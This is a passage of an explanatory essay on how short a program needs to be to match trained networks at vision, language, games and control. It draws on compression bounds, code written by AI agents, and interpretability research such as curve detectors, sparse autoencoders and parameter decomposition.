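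Similar guarantees now exist for language models as large as LLaMA 2. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces them to a 2024 method that combines random directions with a compact way of adjusting a model's weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cautions that the guarantees apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

Qiu and colleagues get the strongest guarantees so far for models with about a billion weights, using the code in which a teacher network selects a student's training examples. Language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, compress to about 1 bit per weight. A model with a billion weights would therefore take 1 billion bits, or six working years to read. The number of bits per weight also falls as models grow. At a fixed level of performance, the whole code became shorter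 even as the number of weights rose a hundredfold, because larger networks learn from fewer examples, so the code records fewer choices.

This shortens only the description. Recovering the weights still takes about as much computation as the original training. AlphaZero's rules and training code are similar, in that they are short but take a long time to turn into a trained network.

### Small recognisers and fixed formulas

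Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that researchers could not readily compress ImageNet image-recognition networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Their evidence is mixed, since in one of the papers they cite, Li and colleagues found that ImageNet needed over 500,000.

Small networks designed since then are consistent with the floor. The smallest version of Google's MobileNet (2017) has about 500,000 weights and identifies roughly half of ImageNet's test photographs with its first guess. Apple's MobileViT-XXS (2021) has 1.3 million weights and identifies 69%, compared with about 57% for AlexNet. At 16 bits a weight, MobileViT-XXS takes up 21 million bits, which a person could read in about six weeks. A fairly good recogniser for 1,000 categories can therefore be short enough to read.

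Higher accuracy has taken far more weights. Google's CoCa (2022) reached 91% accuracy with 2.1 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as MobileViT-XXS. Its error rate was 9%, compared with 31% for the smaller network. If the error rate falls as a power of the number of weights, these results imply that halving it takes about 60 times as many weights. That figure falls between the results for exponents of 1.24 and 1.083 in the long-tail table. It is probably too high, because CoCa wasn't designed to be small and was also trained to write captions.

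A formula can replace part of a vision network. The *scattering transform*, developed by Stéphane Mallat and colleagues, compares each part of an image with fixed wave patterns of several sizes and orientations. It discards the sign of each result and averages over a small area, then repeats the process to recover some of the detail that averaging removed. The transform requires no training, and its mathematics fits on a page or two.

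Scattering's fixed formulas were nearly sufficient for classifying digits but not photographs. With a trained classifier on top, scattering misclassified fewer than one MNIST digit in 200. In 2015, a version for CIFAR-10 classified about 82% of photographs correctly, when fully trained networks were already above 90%.

*Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Edouard Oyallon, Eugene Belilovsky and Sergey Zagoruyko, 2017) used scattering, a fixed formula, for the first layers of a network and trained the rest. On ImageNet, it reports about the same accuracy as ResNet-18, a standard network with every layer trained. But the hybrid had 12.8 million weights and ResNet-18 has 11.7 million, so the formula didn't make the program shorter. Most of a network's weights, and so most of the program's length, are in the later layers, which combine simple patterns into objects. In 2020, John Zarka and colleagues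 followed scattering with only a single trained dictionary of patterns and a classifier. Their network was more accurate than AlexNet, but the dictionary still had to be learned from data.

### What speakers learn and what weights can store

For language, there is an estimate that doesn't depend on networks. The figure of 1.5 megabytes that Lillicrap and Kording cite comes from Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They added up separate estimates of what an adult English speaker has learned about the language:

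| Kind of knowledge | Best guess, in bits | Range, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Which sounds make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| What words mean | 12,000,000 | 550,000 to 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Syntax | 700 | 134 to 1,394 |

Word meanings make up 96% of the total, at about 300 bits for each of 40,000 words. They are also the least certain part, with a high estimate more than seventy times the low one. The figure for syntax is very small compared with the 1,700-page grammar that Halevy and colleagues mention. It counts only the information needed to choose the right sentence structures from a set of possibilities, not the information needed to describe those possibilities. As with Bob's 512 bytes, the figure assumes that the learner already has a great deal.

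Even the top of the range, about 41 million bits in total, would take only three months to read, though knowledge of the world would add to that.

Two groups have measured how much a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, with random birthdays, employers and home towns, so that they knew how much information there was to learn. The models stored about 2 bits of fact per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits made no difference. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues used random strings instead and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight.

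By the first measure, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Reading that many bits would take over eighty working years, so a program that had to contain every fact in a large library could well be too long for one person to read. But the figure is a capacity, measured with facts deliberately generated without a pattern. It doesn't show how many unrelated facts a real library contains, or how many a useful conversation requires.

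Smaller models have caught up with much larger ones on many tests. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* tracks the smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights. In 2024 it was Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion, or 142 times fewer. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues estimate in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2025) that the capability per weight of open models doubles about every three and a half months.

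PaLM was therefore at least a hundred times longer than this exam requires. But according to Microsoft's report on Phi-3-mini, that model is too small to store much factual knowledge and does poorly on trivia questions. Better training seems to reduce the length needed for general skills much more than the length needed for facts, as the long-tail argument would predict. At 4 bits a weight, Phi-3-mini is still 15 billion bits long, which would take about ninety years to read.

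### Whether compressed networks are easier to read

Lillicrap and Kording say that compressed ImageNet networks are not understandable "in any meaningful sense", and the compression methods give no reason to expect them to be. Pruning comes closest to helping because it leaves fewer connections to trace, but the pruned AlexNet still had almost 7 million. Quantization keeps every connection but stores its strength less precisely. A prequential code contains no weights, only corrections to a series of predictions.

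Attempts to make a network readable can make it longer. Lillicrap and Kording cite a 2017 experiment in which Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained a decision tree to imitate a digit-reading network. The tree classifies a digit by comparing the image with eight learned patterns, one after another. It got 96.8% of digits right, compared with 99.2% for the network. A full tree of that depth has 255 patterns of 784 numbers each, or about 200,000 numbers, more than four times as many as the convolutional network that Li and colleagues compressed to 290 numbers. People can follow the path for one digit, but the patterns often look like smudges with no obvious meaning.

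Like Shuvaev and colleagues' "genomes", the compressed pole-balancing network is short but opaque. Li and colleagues needed only four trained numbers, and engineers can write a controller by hand that also has four:

force = a × position + b × speed + c × angle + d × rate of tilt

A reader can see what each number in the formula does. A larger c, for example, makes the cart respond more strongly when the pole leans. A reader can't interpret the four numbers from random directions this way, because each one changes all 562 weights at once.

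## What programs written by AI agents achieve without trained networks

Engineers can write the pole-balancing formula by hand, but larger sets of rules usually take too much labour to write and update. AI coding agents can now do this work with little human effort, writing, running and correcting the code themselves. They should succeed where human rule-writers failed if labour was the main obstacle, but fail at roughly the same points if the tasks themselves need very long programs.

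Weng (2026) argues in *Learning Beyond Gradients* that many hand-written rules looked hopeless only because they were too much work for people to maintain. Weng maintains EnvPool, a package that runs games and simulated robots for AI experiments, and wanted lightweight automatic players to check that the games worked. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote them using the model GPT-5.4. When asked simply for a strategy that solves the Atari game Breakout, Codex produced a mediocre result.

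Codex did much better when Weng asked it to keep testing and revising its code. It tested what each action did, wrote code to locate the objects in the game and choose actions, and played full games with it. Then it logged the scores, studied videos of the failures and edited the code. It also simplified the code from time to time and checked that the score hadn't fallen.

### Breakout, one failure at a time

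In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing two walls gives the maximum score of 864. Codex first found the paddle, ball and bricks on the screen by their colours, then worked out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory held their positions. Its first program predicted where the ball would come down and moved the paddle there. It scored 99, and an early adjustment to its aim raised the score to 387. The table shows the edits that followed.

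| Score before | What went wrong | Edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 387 | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, shift the paddle's target by up to 12 pixels | 507 |
| 507 | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such a ball | 839 |
| 839 | Late in the game, the shifts pulled the paddle away from the ball | On the second wall, reduce the shift as the ball approaches, and correct for a 2-pixel drift of the paddle | 864 |

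Codex also tried many edits that had no effect. The final program scored 864 in all three of its test games. Codex then replaced the code that read the console's memory with code that found coloured shapes on the screen. This version reached 864 after only 14,504 more steps of play because the strategy was already finished.

A person can read each of these edits and see why it helps. Whole programs can be short enough to read too. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025), a language model repeatedly revised Python programs that play three Atari games. The best versions scored 353 at Breakout, 1,200 at Space Invaders and a perfect 21 at Pong, comparable to networks trained with two standard methods. They were 125 to 146 lines long, so a person could read one in about five minutes.

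The model had a lot of help, though. People wrote the starting code, which already had 49 to 117 lines, and suggested strategies such as tunnelling through the bricks. A separate library, OCAtari, supplied the position, size and speed of every object, so the programs didn't have to process images.

### Simulated bodies and the other Atari games

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. Codex's first program for it swung the legs in a fixed rhythm and averaged 2,291 points. Steering corrections and a more elaborate rhythm raised the average to 3,162, but a broad search for better settings did not reliably improve it.

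Codex then wrote a program that plans ahead. At every step, it starts from the rhythm, tries dozens of small corrections in a physics simulator, and scores what each would lead to over the next few steps. It then applies the first action of the best plan. After further tuning, the program averaged just over 6,000 points, in the range that trained networks commonly reach. A similar program for HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal that Shuvaev and colleagues also used, averaged 11,836.7.

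VizDoom tests vision more directly, because the player sees a three-dimensional scene in the first person. For one VizDoom battle level, Codex wrote a program that picks out monsters and supplies by colour and shape. It attacks any monster it detects, looks for supplies when health or ammunition is low, and otherwise explores. It also reads a few numbers, such as health, directly from the game. These simple rules about colour and shape were evidently enough visual processing to play the level. The program averaged 557 points over ten games, but Weng gives no score for a trained network on this level, so it is hard to tell how good that is.

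To check whether these examples were just lucky, Weng ran Codex on 57 Atari games. Codex made six attempts at each, three using the screen and three using the game's memory, with no human help and no access to the games' source code. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score, the screen versions had a median of 0.32 after a million steps of play. That was well above networks trained for the same number of steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. After nearly 10 million steps the median was 0.81, while two versions of PPO reached 0.88 and 0.92.

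The programs therefore improved faster at first, but the networks ended slightly ahead. The comparison counts only steps of play and leaves out the cost of running Codex. Results varied a lot between games. The programs did relatively well at Tennis and Skiing, while PPO was far better at Video Pinball and Road Runner.

The programs showed a different weakness in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross rooms full of traps in the right order. One run reached 400 points with a short program, but it only replayed a memorised route of 86 fixed action sequences, using almost no information from the screen. Weng thinks such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

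Weng also doubts that lines of code measure how hard a program is to maintain. A 500-line program with clear modules and good tests may be easier to change than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other. This agrees with the earlier calculation about hidden links between modules. Weng expects agents to run into the same problem as people if they keep adding rules without simplifying.

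### What to count

The Ant program's own code may be short, but it gets about half its score by using a physics simulator. The length counted earlier includes the code, any unfamiliar library, stored tables and all the weights of every network the program calls. A fair count also has to include any simulator or physics model the program uses while it runs.

A program's length doesn't include the agent that wrote it or the games the agent practised on, because the finished program runs without them. But if the program calls a language model to choose actions during a game, its length includes the whole model.

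By this rule, the Ant program that scores 3,162 is short, but the length of the one that scores 6,000 includes the MuJoCo simulator. MuJoCo is ordinary code based on textbook mechanics, so people can read it, though it is much longer than the policy. It also gives the program an unusual advantage, because the test runs on the same physics engine. A program for a real robot would have only an approximate model of its own body and the floor.

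Code can also be longer than the network it replaces. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a HalfCheetah controller from ten recorded runs totaling 10,000 steps. The agent used kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that chooses an action by comparing the current state with stored examples. Each example has 17 measurements and 6 joint commands, so a Python controller that keeps them all consists almost entirely of a table of 230,000 numbers, almost forty times as many as in the network that Shuvaev and colleagues trained for HalfCheetah.

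### Controllers for moving fluids

Much shorter programs can control some complicated physical systems. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write programs for 13 simulated problems, such as reducing drag in a turbulent channel or steadying the wake behind a cylinder. The agents could use no more simulation than the trained networks had, and their programs could not use the simulator to look ahead. The best program beat the best trained network on eight problems, matched it on two and did worse on three. In the turbulent channel, it cut drag by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the network.

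One problem involves a thin film of liquid running down a surface, where five jets have to flatten the waves. The program for each jet measures the flow just upstream and calculates, with rounded constants,

shape = average − 0.58 × slope + 0.92 × curvature − 0.23 × last reading

action = 0.03 − 0.35 × (shape 11 steps earlier)

The controller weakens the action slightly for each successive jet, ignores very small actions and smooths the rest over time. It has about nine constants, or under 300 bits at 32 bits each. A reader can see that it waits 11 steps because a wave needs time to travel from the sensor to the jet. When Garnier and colleagues doubled the number of jets, the agent kept the same formula and changed only a few constants, including the delay, which fell to 8 steps.

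The reader can't tell why the curvature is multiplied by 0.92 rather than 0.8, and Garnier and colleagues caution against reading the coefficients as a model of the physics. Their program for the cylinder is harder to interpret because it multiplies the sensor readings by a "learned vector", a list of one number per reading. It scored slightly below the best network. In a test five times the usual length, the program and one of the trained networks stayed stable, while another network lost control.

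These results also bear on whether short programs can handle many inputs at once, as vision requires. The turbulent-channel program receives readings from thousands of points on two walls, but it applies the same small formula at each point and smooths the result with those from neighbouring points. It relies on the locality and symmetry that Lin and colleagues describe. On the cylinder, however, the agent's best program scored worse with measurements from the whole flow (−0.33) than with a few sensors (−0.12).

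### Games whose rules the agent can read

Weng's agents had to discover how each Atari game worked. Zhang and colleagues instead let an agent running GPT-6 Astra read the source code of the games and simulators. Its programs beat networks trained by trial and error on 15 of 16 tasks. In one maze, where the player must find a key and open a door, the agent needed 1,789 steps of practice to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, a method in which a network learns to predict its surroundings, needed 400,000.

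The resulting rules are easy to follow. In a battle from the game StarCraft, for example, each long-range unit retreats when a close-combat enemy comes within 2.8 map units, then turns back to shoot. But when the agents had only recorded data to practise on, they did worse at precise movement. Their programs averaged 59.9 on simulated walking and running, compared with 80.6 for the best trained method. On tasks with a robot hand they averaged 17.4, while simply imitating the recordings scored 34.8.

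*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) compared agents with human programmers on 12 games from an annual student competition at Tsinghua University, using 1,920 programs that people had entered. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, took first place in six games. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest.

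We would expect this pattern if agents do worse as a task's description grows. People had already entered better programs for the harder games, so the pattern doesn't show that those games need very long programs. Unless those entries contain large trained networks, fairly short programs exist that the agents failed to find. Revising programs was also difficult. One agent took its program for the game Dorado from 41st place to second, but some edits along the way dropped it to 43rd and 46th, and the agent had to restore an earlier version. In three other games, its programs stopped improving after the first few revisions.

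Instead of a policy, an agent can write a *code world model*, a program that predicts the result of each move. In the method Murphy (2026) describes in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making*, a language model receives a game's rules and some recorded play, then writes a function that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The recordings serve as tests, and the model revises the function until it passes them. A search program then plays the game by using the function to try many possible continuations. This is Shannon's search, except that it stops early and estimates who is ahead.

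Card games are harder because the program also has to guess the hidden cards. When those cards are missing from the recordings too, the model can need hundreds of attempts to write correct code, and it failed to do so for gin rummy. Murphy also reports that reliable world models are hard to write for complex text games. For these games, a smaller piece of code checked only whether a move was legal, while the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the moves. With this check, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 9 of 16 two-player games, but under the accounting rule, all of Flash's weights count as part of the program. On one-player games, code that ran without any language model averaged 0.870, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2's 0.844.

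### Recognising images and answering questions

Weng is much less hopeful about photographs and, according to the article, can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network, given what is known today. Like Hinton's remark about pedestrians, this is an informed expectation, not a result. It dates from May 2026, when Weng had tested only GPT-5.4.

Newer models give some evidence on simpler images. In experiments at the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks directly, with no training (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's network for a miniature version of Breakout used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and two AI models translated it into Python that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. Networks of this kind are really programs, and *Compiling Known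 Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) also describes them as "programs in network form".

Astra's networks for handwritten digits got 49.6% right on average. They used strokes, loops and bars to identify digits, and recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of 9s. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82.0%, and a trained network of the same size scored 96.7%. Astra had a harder job than Codex because it had to answer in a single reply, without seeing any of the images or running any code. The experiment shows that a model can't simply write down how digits look. It doesn't show how far an agent could get by studying its mistakes, as Codex did in Breakout.

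The averaging method is a short program with a few lines of code and ten pictures of 784 pixels each, or about 63,000 bits at 8 bits a pixel. A person can see what the pictures represent, but they were computed from 60,000 examples rather than from anyone's description of a digit.

Small colour photographs were harder still. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write networks to classify the photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Working from raw pixels, the networks classified 21% to 28% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Ok and Lee suggest that the model did badly because the weight on a single pixel has no meaning that a writer can name. Similarly, the speech recognisers described earlier relied on many weak clues that no expert could write down.

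The models did better with language, where they can put much of their knowledge into words. Ok and Lee gave three of them ten sample questions from a school science test and let them design any program. All three wrote facts in plain English, such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", and compiled them into a table. To answer a question, the program takes each of the four options and looks for the facts that best match both that option and the question. The most accurate version got 54.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 82.1% for a small language model trained on large amounts of text.

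Claude's first version had 4,288 facts, which a person could read in about three hours, plus a list that sorts 361,150 words into groups with similar meanings. Reading the list would take about another 55 hours, assuming ten characters a word. The program is easy to check and correct because most answers depend on one fact, and deleting a fact changes only about one of the 3,530 test answers.

For the same reason, each new fact adds very little. Between the first and fifth versions, the program grew 3.6 times as long, but its error rate fell only from 49.2% to 45.6%. If the error kept falling as a power of the length, halving it would take a program more than 100,000 times as long. Two versions are too few to make that figure reliable, and the models may have written the wrong facts, as Cyc's builders may have done. But the slow improvement looks much more like a long tail than R1's improvement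 did.

The programs also do little beyond looking things up. They can't combine several facts to infer a new one, and their accuracy on a broader exam, MMLU, was close to guessing. Claude's program scored 42.3 out of 100 at finding the answer to a question in a passage, while people score about 91. Sorting news articles into four topics was easier, and networks that Claude wrote without seeing any articles got about 84% right, probably because a few words are usually enough to identify the topic.

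### Programs that call trained networks

Readable programs for vision usually call a trained network. Two systems from 2023, VisProg and ViperGPT, made this approach well known. In each, a language model reads a question about a picture and writes a short program to answer it. For example, when asked how many muffins each child in a picture should get for a fair share, ViperGPT writes code that finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

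The program is only a few lines long, and anyone can check the division. But the command that finds muffins calls a trained detector, so, as with is_cat, a simple name makes the difficult part look easy. ViperGPT could also pass simple questions about an image to BLIP-2, a network whose largest versions have about 12 billion weights.

Newer systems divide the work in a similar way. In another of Ok and Lee's experiments, Claude wrote a table for CIFAR-10 that got 96.1% of photographs right. But its input came from DINOv2, a trained network that had already turned each photograph into a few meaningful codes. Ordinary training on the same codes did about as well with only 100 labelled photographs, so DINOv2 supplied nearly all the ability to see. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) deals with everyday jobs that are hard to capture in clean rules, such as spotting the important lines in a computer's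 log. It turns a plain-English description of the job into a small file, which a network with 0.6 billion weights then runs. That network corresponds to the interpreter in the invariance theorem, and the file can be short only because the network is so large.

For each system, the table gives the length of one network it uses, at 16 bits per weight. The DINOv2 figure assumes the smallest version, which has about 21 million weights.

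| System | Network | Length in bits | Working years to read, at the slowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViperGPT | BLIP-2 | 192 billion | 1,100 |
| *Program-as-Weights* | Its interpreter | 9.6 billion | 56 |
| Ok and Lee's table for photographs | DINOv2 | 0.34 billion | 2 |

These lengths are only upper limits. Dividing the work between networks and code also has some value. If ViperGPT gives a wrong answer about the muffins, a reader can see whether it miscounted or did the wrong calculation. Weng recommends a similar division for robots, with small networks for perception and code for rules, safety limits and recovery from mistakes. People could then read how the robot decides what to do, but not how it recognizes what it sees.

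### Why success in games may not carry over

The Atari cartridge for Breakout held 2 kilobytes, or about 16,000 bits. Those bits and the design of the console determine everything that can happen in the game, so the number of special cases is limited. Codex reached the maximum score after a few important edits because there was nothing left to fix. Montezuma's Revenge took up only 8 kilobytes.

Games can still show whether a task with short rules also has a short, fast program. Many of these games do, and labour was the obstacle in the sense that few people would have spent weeks writing such programs by hand. But games can't show how many facts a program needs in a kitchen, because nobody has a list of everything that can happen there.

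Seeing is easier in games too. A Breakout ball always has the same shape and colour, while a real cup may be transparent, chipped or half hidden behind a kettle. Language is also easier in games. In BabyAI, a simulated world where the player follows written instructions such as "go to the red ball", Zhang and colleagues' programs succeeded every time without seeing any demonstrations, while the best trained network averaged 65%. But a small set of rules generates every instruction in BabyAI, and the agent could read those rules in the source code, whereas no such file exists for the ways people ask for a cup of tea.

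Mistakes are also easy to find in games. Codex could replay a failure as many times as needed and see at once from the score whether an edit had helped. The games never changed, so these experiments don't test whether agents can keep a program up to date when its subject is changing. DEC had to do this with XCON, revising about half of its rules every year.

Some narrow tasks outside simulators are nearly as regular as games. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that language models wrote the weights of a network that steers a real tractor. Steering along a planned path depends on a few measurements, such as how far the tractor has drifted and which way it is pointing. Noticing a child in front of the tractor requires vision, and the steering controller does not shorten the program needed for that.

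## Whether trained networks divide into parts a person can follow

The only programs that can recognise ordinary photographs or hold an open-ended conversation came from training. People can read these programs in parts only if trained networks already have parts a person can understand, or if researchers can train networks that do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have looked for such parts in existing networks and have also tried to train networks that have them.

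### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

The best-known success involves InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. It has around 10,000 neurons, according to the online journal Distill, and each neuron calculates one number for each position in an image. *Curve Detectors*, published in Distill, describes ten neurons in an early layer that detect curves, each responding most strongly to curves facing a different direction. Nobody designed them to do this, and the training rewarded the network only for naming the right category.

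Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how a curve-detecting neuron had responded to them. Patches that drew a strong response reliably contained a curve facing the right way. But weak responses were far more common, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also change the response a lot. "Detects curves facing this way" is therefore a useful but inexact description of the neuron.

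*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces how the network builds these detectors. Neurons that respond to edges feed neurons that respond to short lines, and these feed the curve detectors. Each curve detector has positive weights from the line detectors that lie along its curve. The ten detectors are rotated copies of nearly the same design, so understanding one is almost enough to understand them all, and a short explanation can cover about 50,000 weights.

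To test their explanation of how a trained network detects curves, researchers wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying the original weights. The resulting detectors responded much like the trained ones to drawn curves of many sizes and directions, but handled colour and texture less well.

The rebuilt circuit is less than 1% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million weights, and it is an unusually easy part of the network to follow. A curve has a short geometric definition, so anyone can draw one and check the detector. Later layers respond to things like dogs' heads, which have no such definition. As the scattering experiments showed, those layers also hold most of a vision network's weights.

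### Concepts spread over many neurons

Most neurons are harder to describe, especially in language models, where one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once.

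A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network meant to recover these patterns. It rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts or images that activate it.

OpenAI researchers built a dictionary of 16 million entries for one layer of GPT-4. If each entry had a 100-character label, reading all the labels would take about twelve working years. When the researchers replaced the layer's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

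A larger dictionary can also give a worse explanation. An entry for dogs may split into one for each breed, and in the extreme case the dictionary becomes a table of everything the network has seen. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) therefore judges a dictionary by how many bits it takes to describe the network's activity to a given accuracy. On handwritten digits, this measure favoured dictionaries of pen strokes over those of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

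*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same principle to vision networks. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can choose any combination of entries, while a *block-sparse* one chooses whole groups. If there are G groups of b entries each, and k groups are active, saying which entries are active takes

ordinary: log₂ (number of ways to choose k × b entries from G × b)

block-sparse: log₂ (number of ways to choose k groups from G)

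If 16,000 entries are divided into 4,000 groups of four and eight groups are active, it takes 329 bits to specify the 32 active entries individually and 80 bits to specify the eight groups. For real vision networks, the whole description was shortest with groups of two to four entries. This suggests that earlier tools made some visual concepts look more complicated than they are by splitting each one into separate entries.

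Shorter descriptions of a network's activity still don't explain how it gets from one layer to the next. That calculation depends on the weights.

### Dividing the weights

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) defines the mechanisms as the set of components that minimises the description length of the network's behaviour, averaged over its training data. The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

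Their first method was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for anything but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by using much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one table of weights and does one simple thing:

output of a piece = (how well the input matches pattern v) × pattern u

In toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the new method identified them more accurately than the old one had.

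In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a further version of the method to a small but complete language model with 67 million weights. They divided 24 of the model's tables of weights, which hold about 28 million weights, into roughly 10,000 active pieces. The model needed an average of only 205 pieces at each position in a text. Most of the pieces they examined responded to a recognisable kind of input, such as an opening bracket.

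Each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down, depending on which table it belongs to. All 10,000 pieces together take between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the decomposition may not make the model shorter. But each prediction uses only a small part of the program, as people who believe in reading by parts hope. The 205 pieces used at one position take at most 0.8 million numbers, less than 3% of the 28 million. If each piece had a 200-character description, a person could read all 10,000 descriptions in about 30 hours, and the 205 for a single prediction in 37 minutes.

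However, the short path is less faithful than the whole. In the table, loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
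| Only pieces rated as having any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces rated above half importance | 3.02 | 8% |

At a loss of 2.94, the model typically gives the correct next token about 20% less probability than the original does. Closing that gap took the last 88% of the training, as we would expect from the long-tail argument.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most damage. The model's predictions had changed noticeably after 20 rounds of searching, and after 160 they bore almost no relation to the original's. The researchers don't think a good decomposition has to survive every such attack, but the result shows that these explanations are much better on average than in the worst case.

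A stricter test can lead to a much longer explanation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with 55% probability. A circuit of 14 pieces still makes the right prediction when the researchers remove everything outside it, but it fails completely when they bring back the other pieces in the most harmful combination they can find. With this stricter test in mind, they found a circuit of 162 pieces for almost the same prediction, made two symbols earlier.

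They also edited the model by changing individual pieces. Changing one made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face, writing "o" after ":". But a standard method of retraining, given 947 examples, did the same with fewer side effects. Understanding a piece well enough to change it was useful, but it didn't yet give better control than retraining.

### What a partial explanation can prove

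A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps to prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on tiny transformers they had trained to pick the largest number in a list. Transformers are the type of network used in language models.

The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four places and 64 possible numbers for each, there are about 16.8 million lists. Someone who knows how the network finds the largest number can skip most of this work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers turn an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. A good explanation gives a proof that is quick to check and a minimum close to the network's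 true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but that less was lost when the explanation was more faithful. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation may account for most of a table of weights but leave a remainder that looks like noise. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, but a proof has to allow for the most harm it could do at every step. These worst cases build up like the errors in Poggio's limit for modules that run in sequence.

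They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would avoid much of the problem. Such guarantees would be enough for many uses of a language model, but they would not show whether a car will ever fail to brake for a child. The difficulty also appeared even though their networks had a single layer and the task was one that a programmer can write in one line.

### Training networks with few connections

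There are several possible reasons why networks are so hard to divide into parts. Researchers' tools may miss parts that are there. Training may have mixed the parts together, even though a tidier network could do the same job. Or the task may have no tidy solution.

Some of the results above suggest that researchers' tools can miss parts that a network does have. Bushnaq and colleagues found attention behaviours, which move information from one word to another, spread across several of the network's attention heads. Researchers who treated each head as a separate part would have missed them. The shorter descriptions from block-sparse autoencoders are similar evidence for vision.

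In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to stay at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, they deleted as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set standard, then counted the connections left.

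The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. This is the clearest evidence that training is part of the problem, because smaller circuits could do these tasks and ordinary training had not produced them.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The parts of this circuit have 41 connections in all, so a reader who didn't know the task in advance would also have to consider the other 32. Gao and colleagues think that would be manageable.

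Another circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with one square bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it close too many brackets by putting unmatched ones in an earlier comment. Predicting these new mistakes makes the explanation much more convincing than if it only fit examples already seen.

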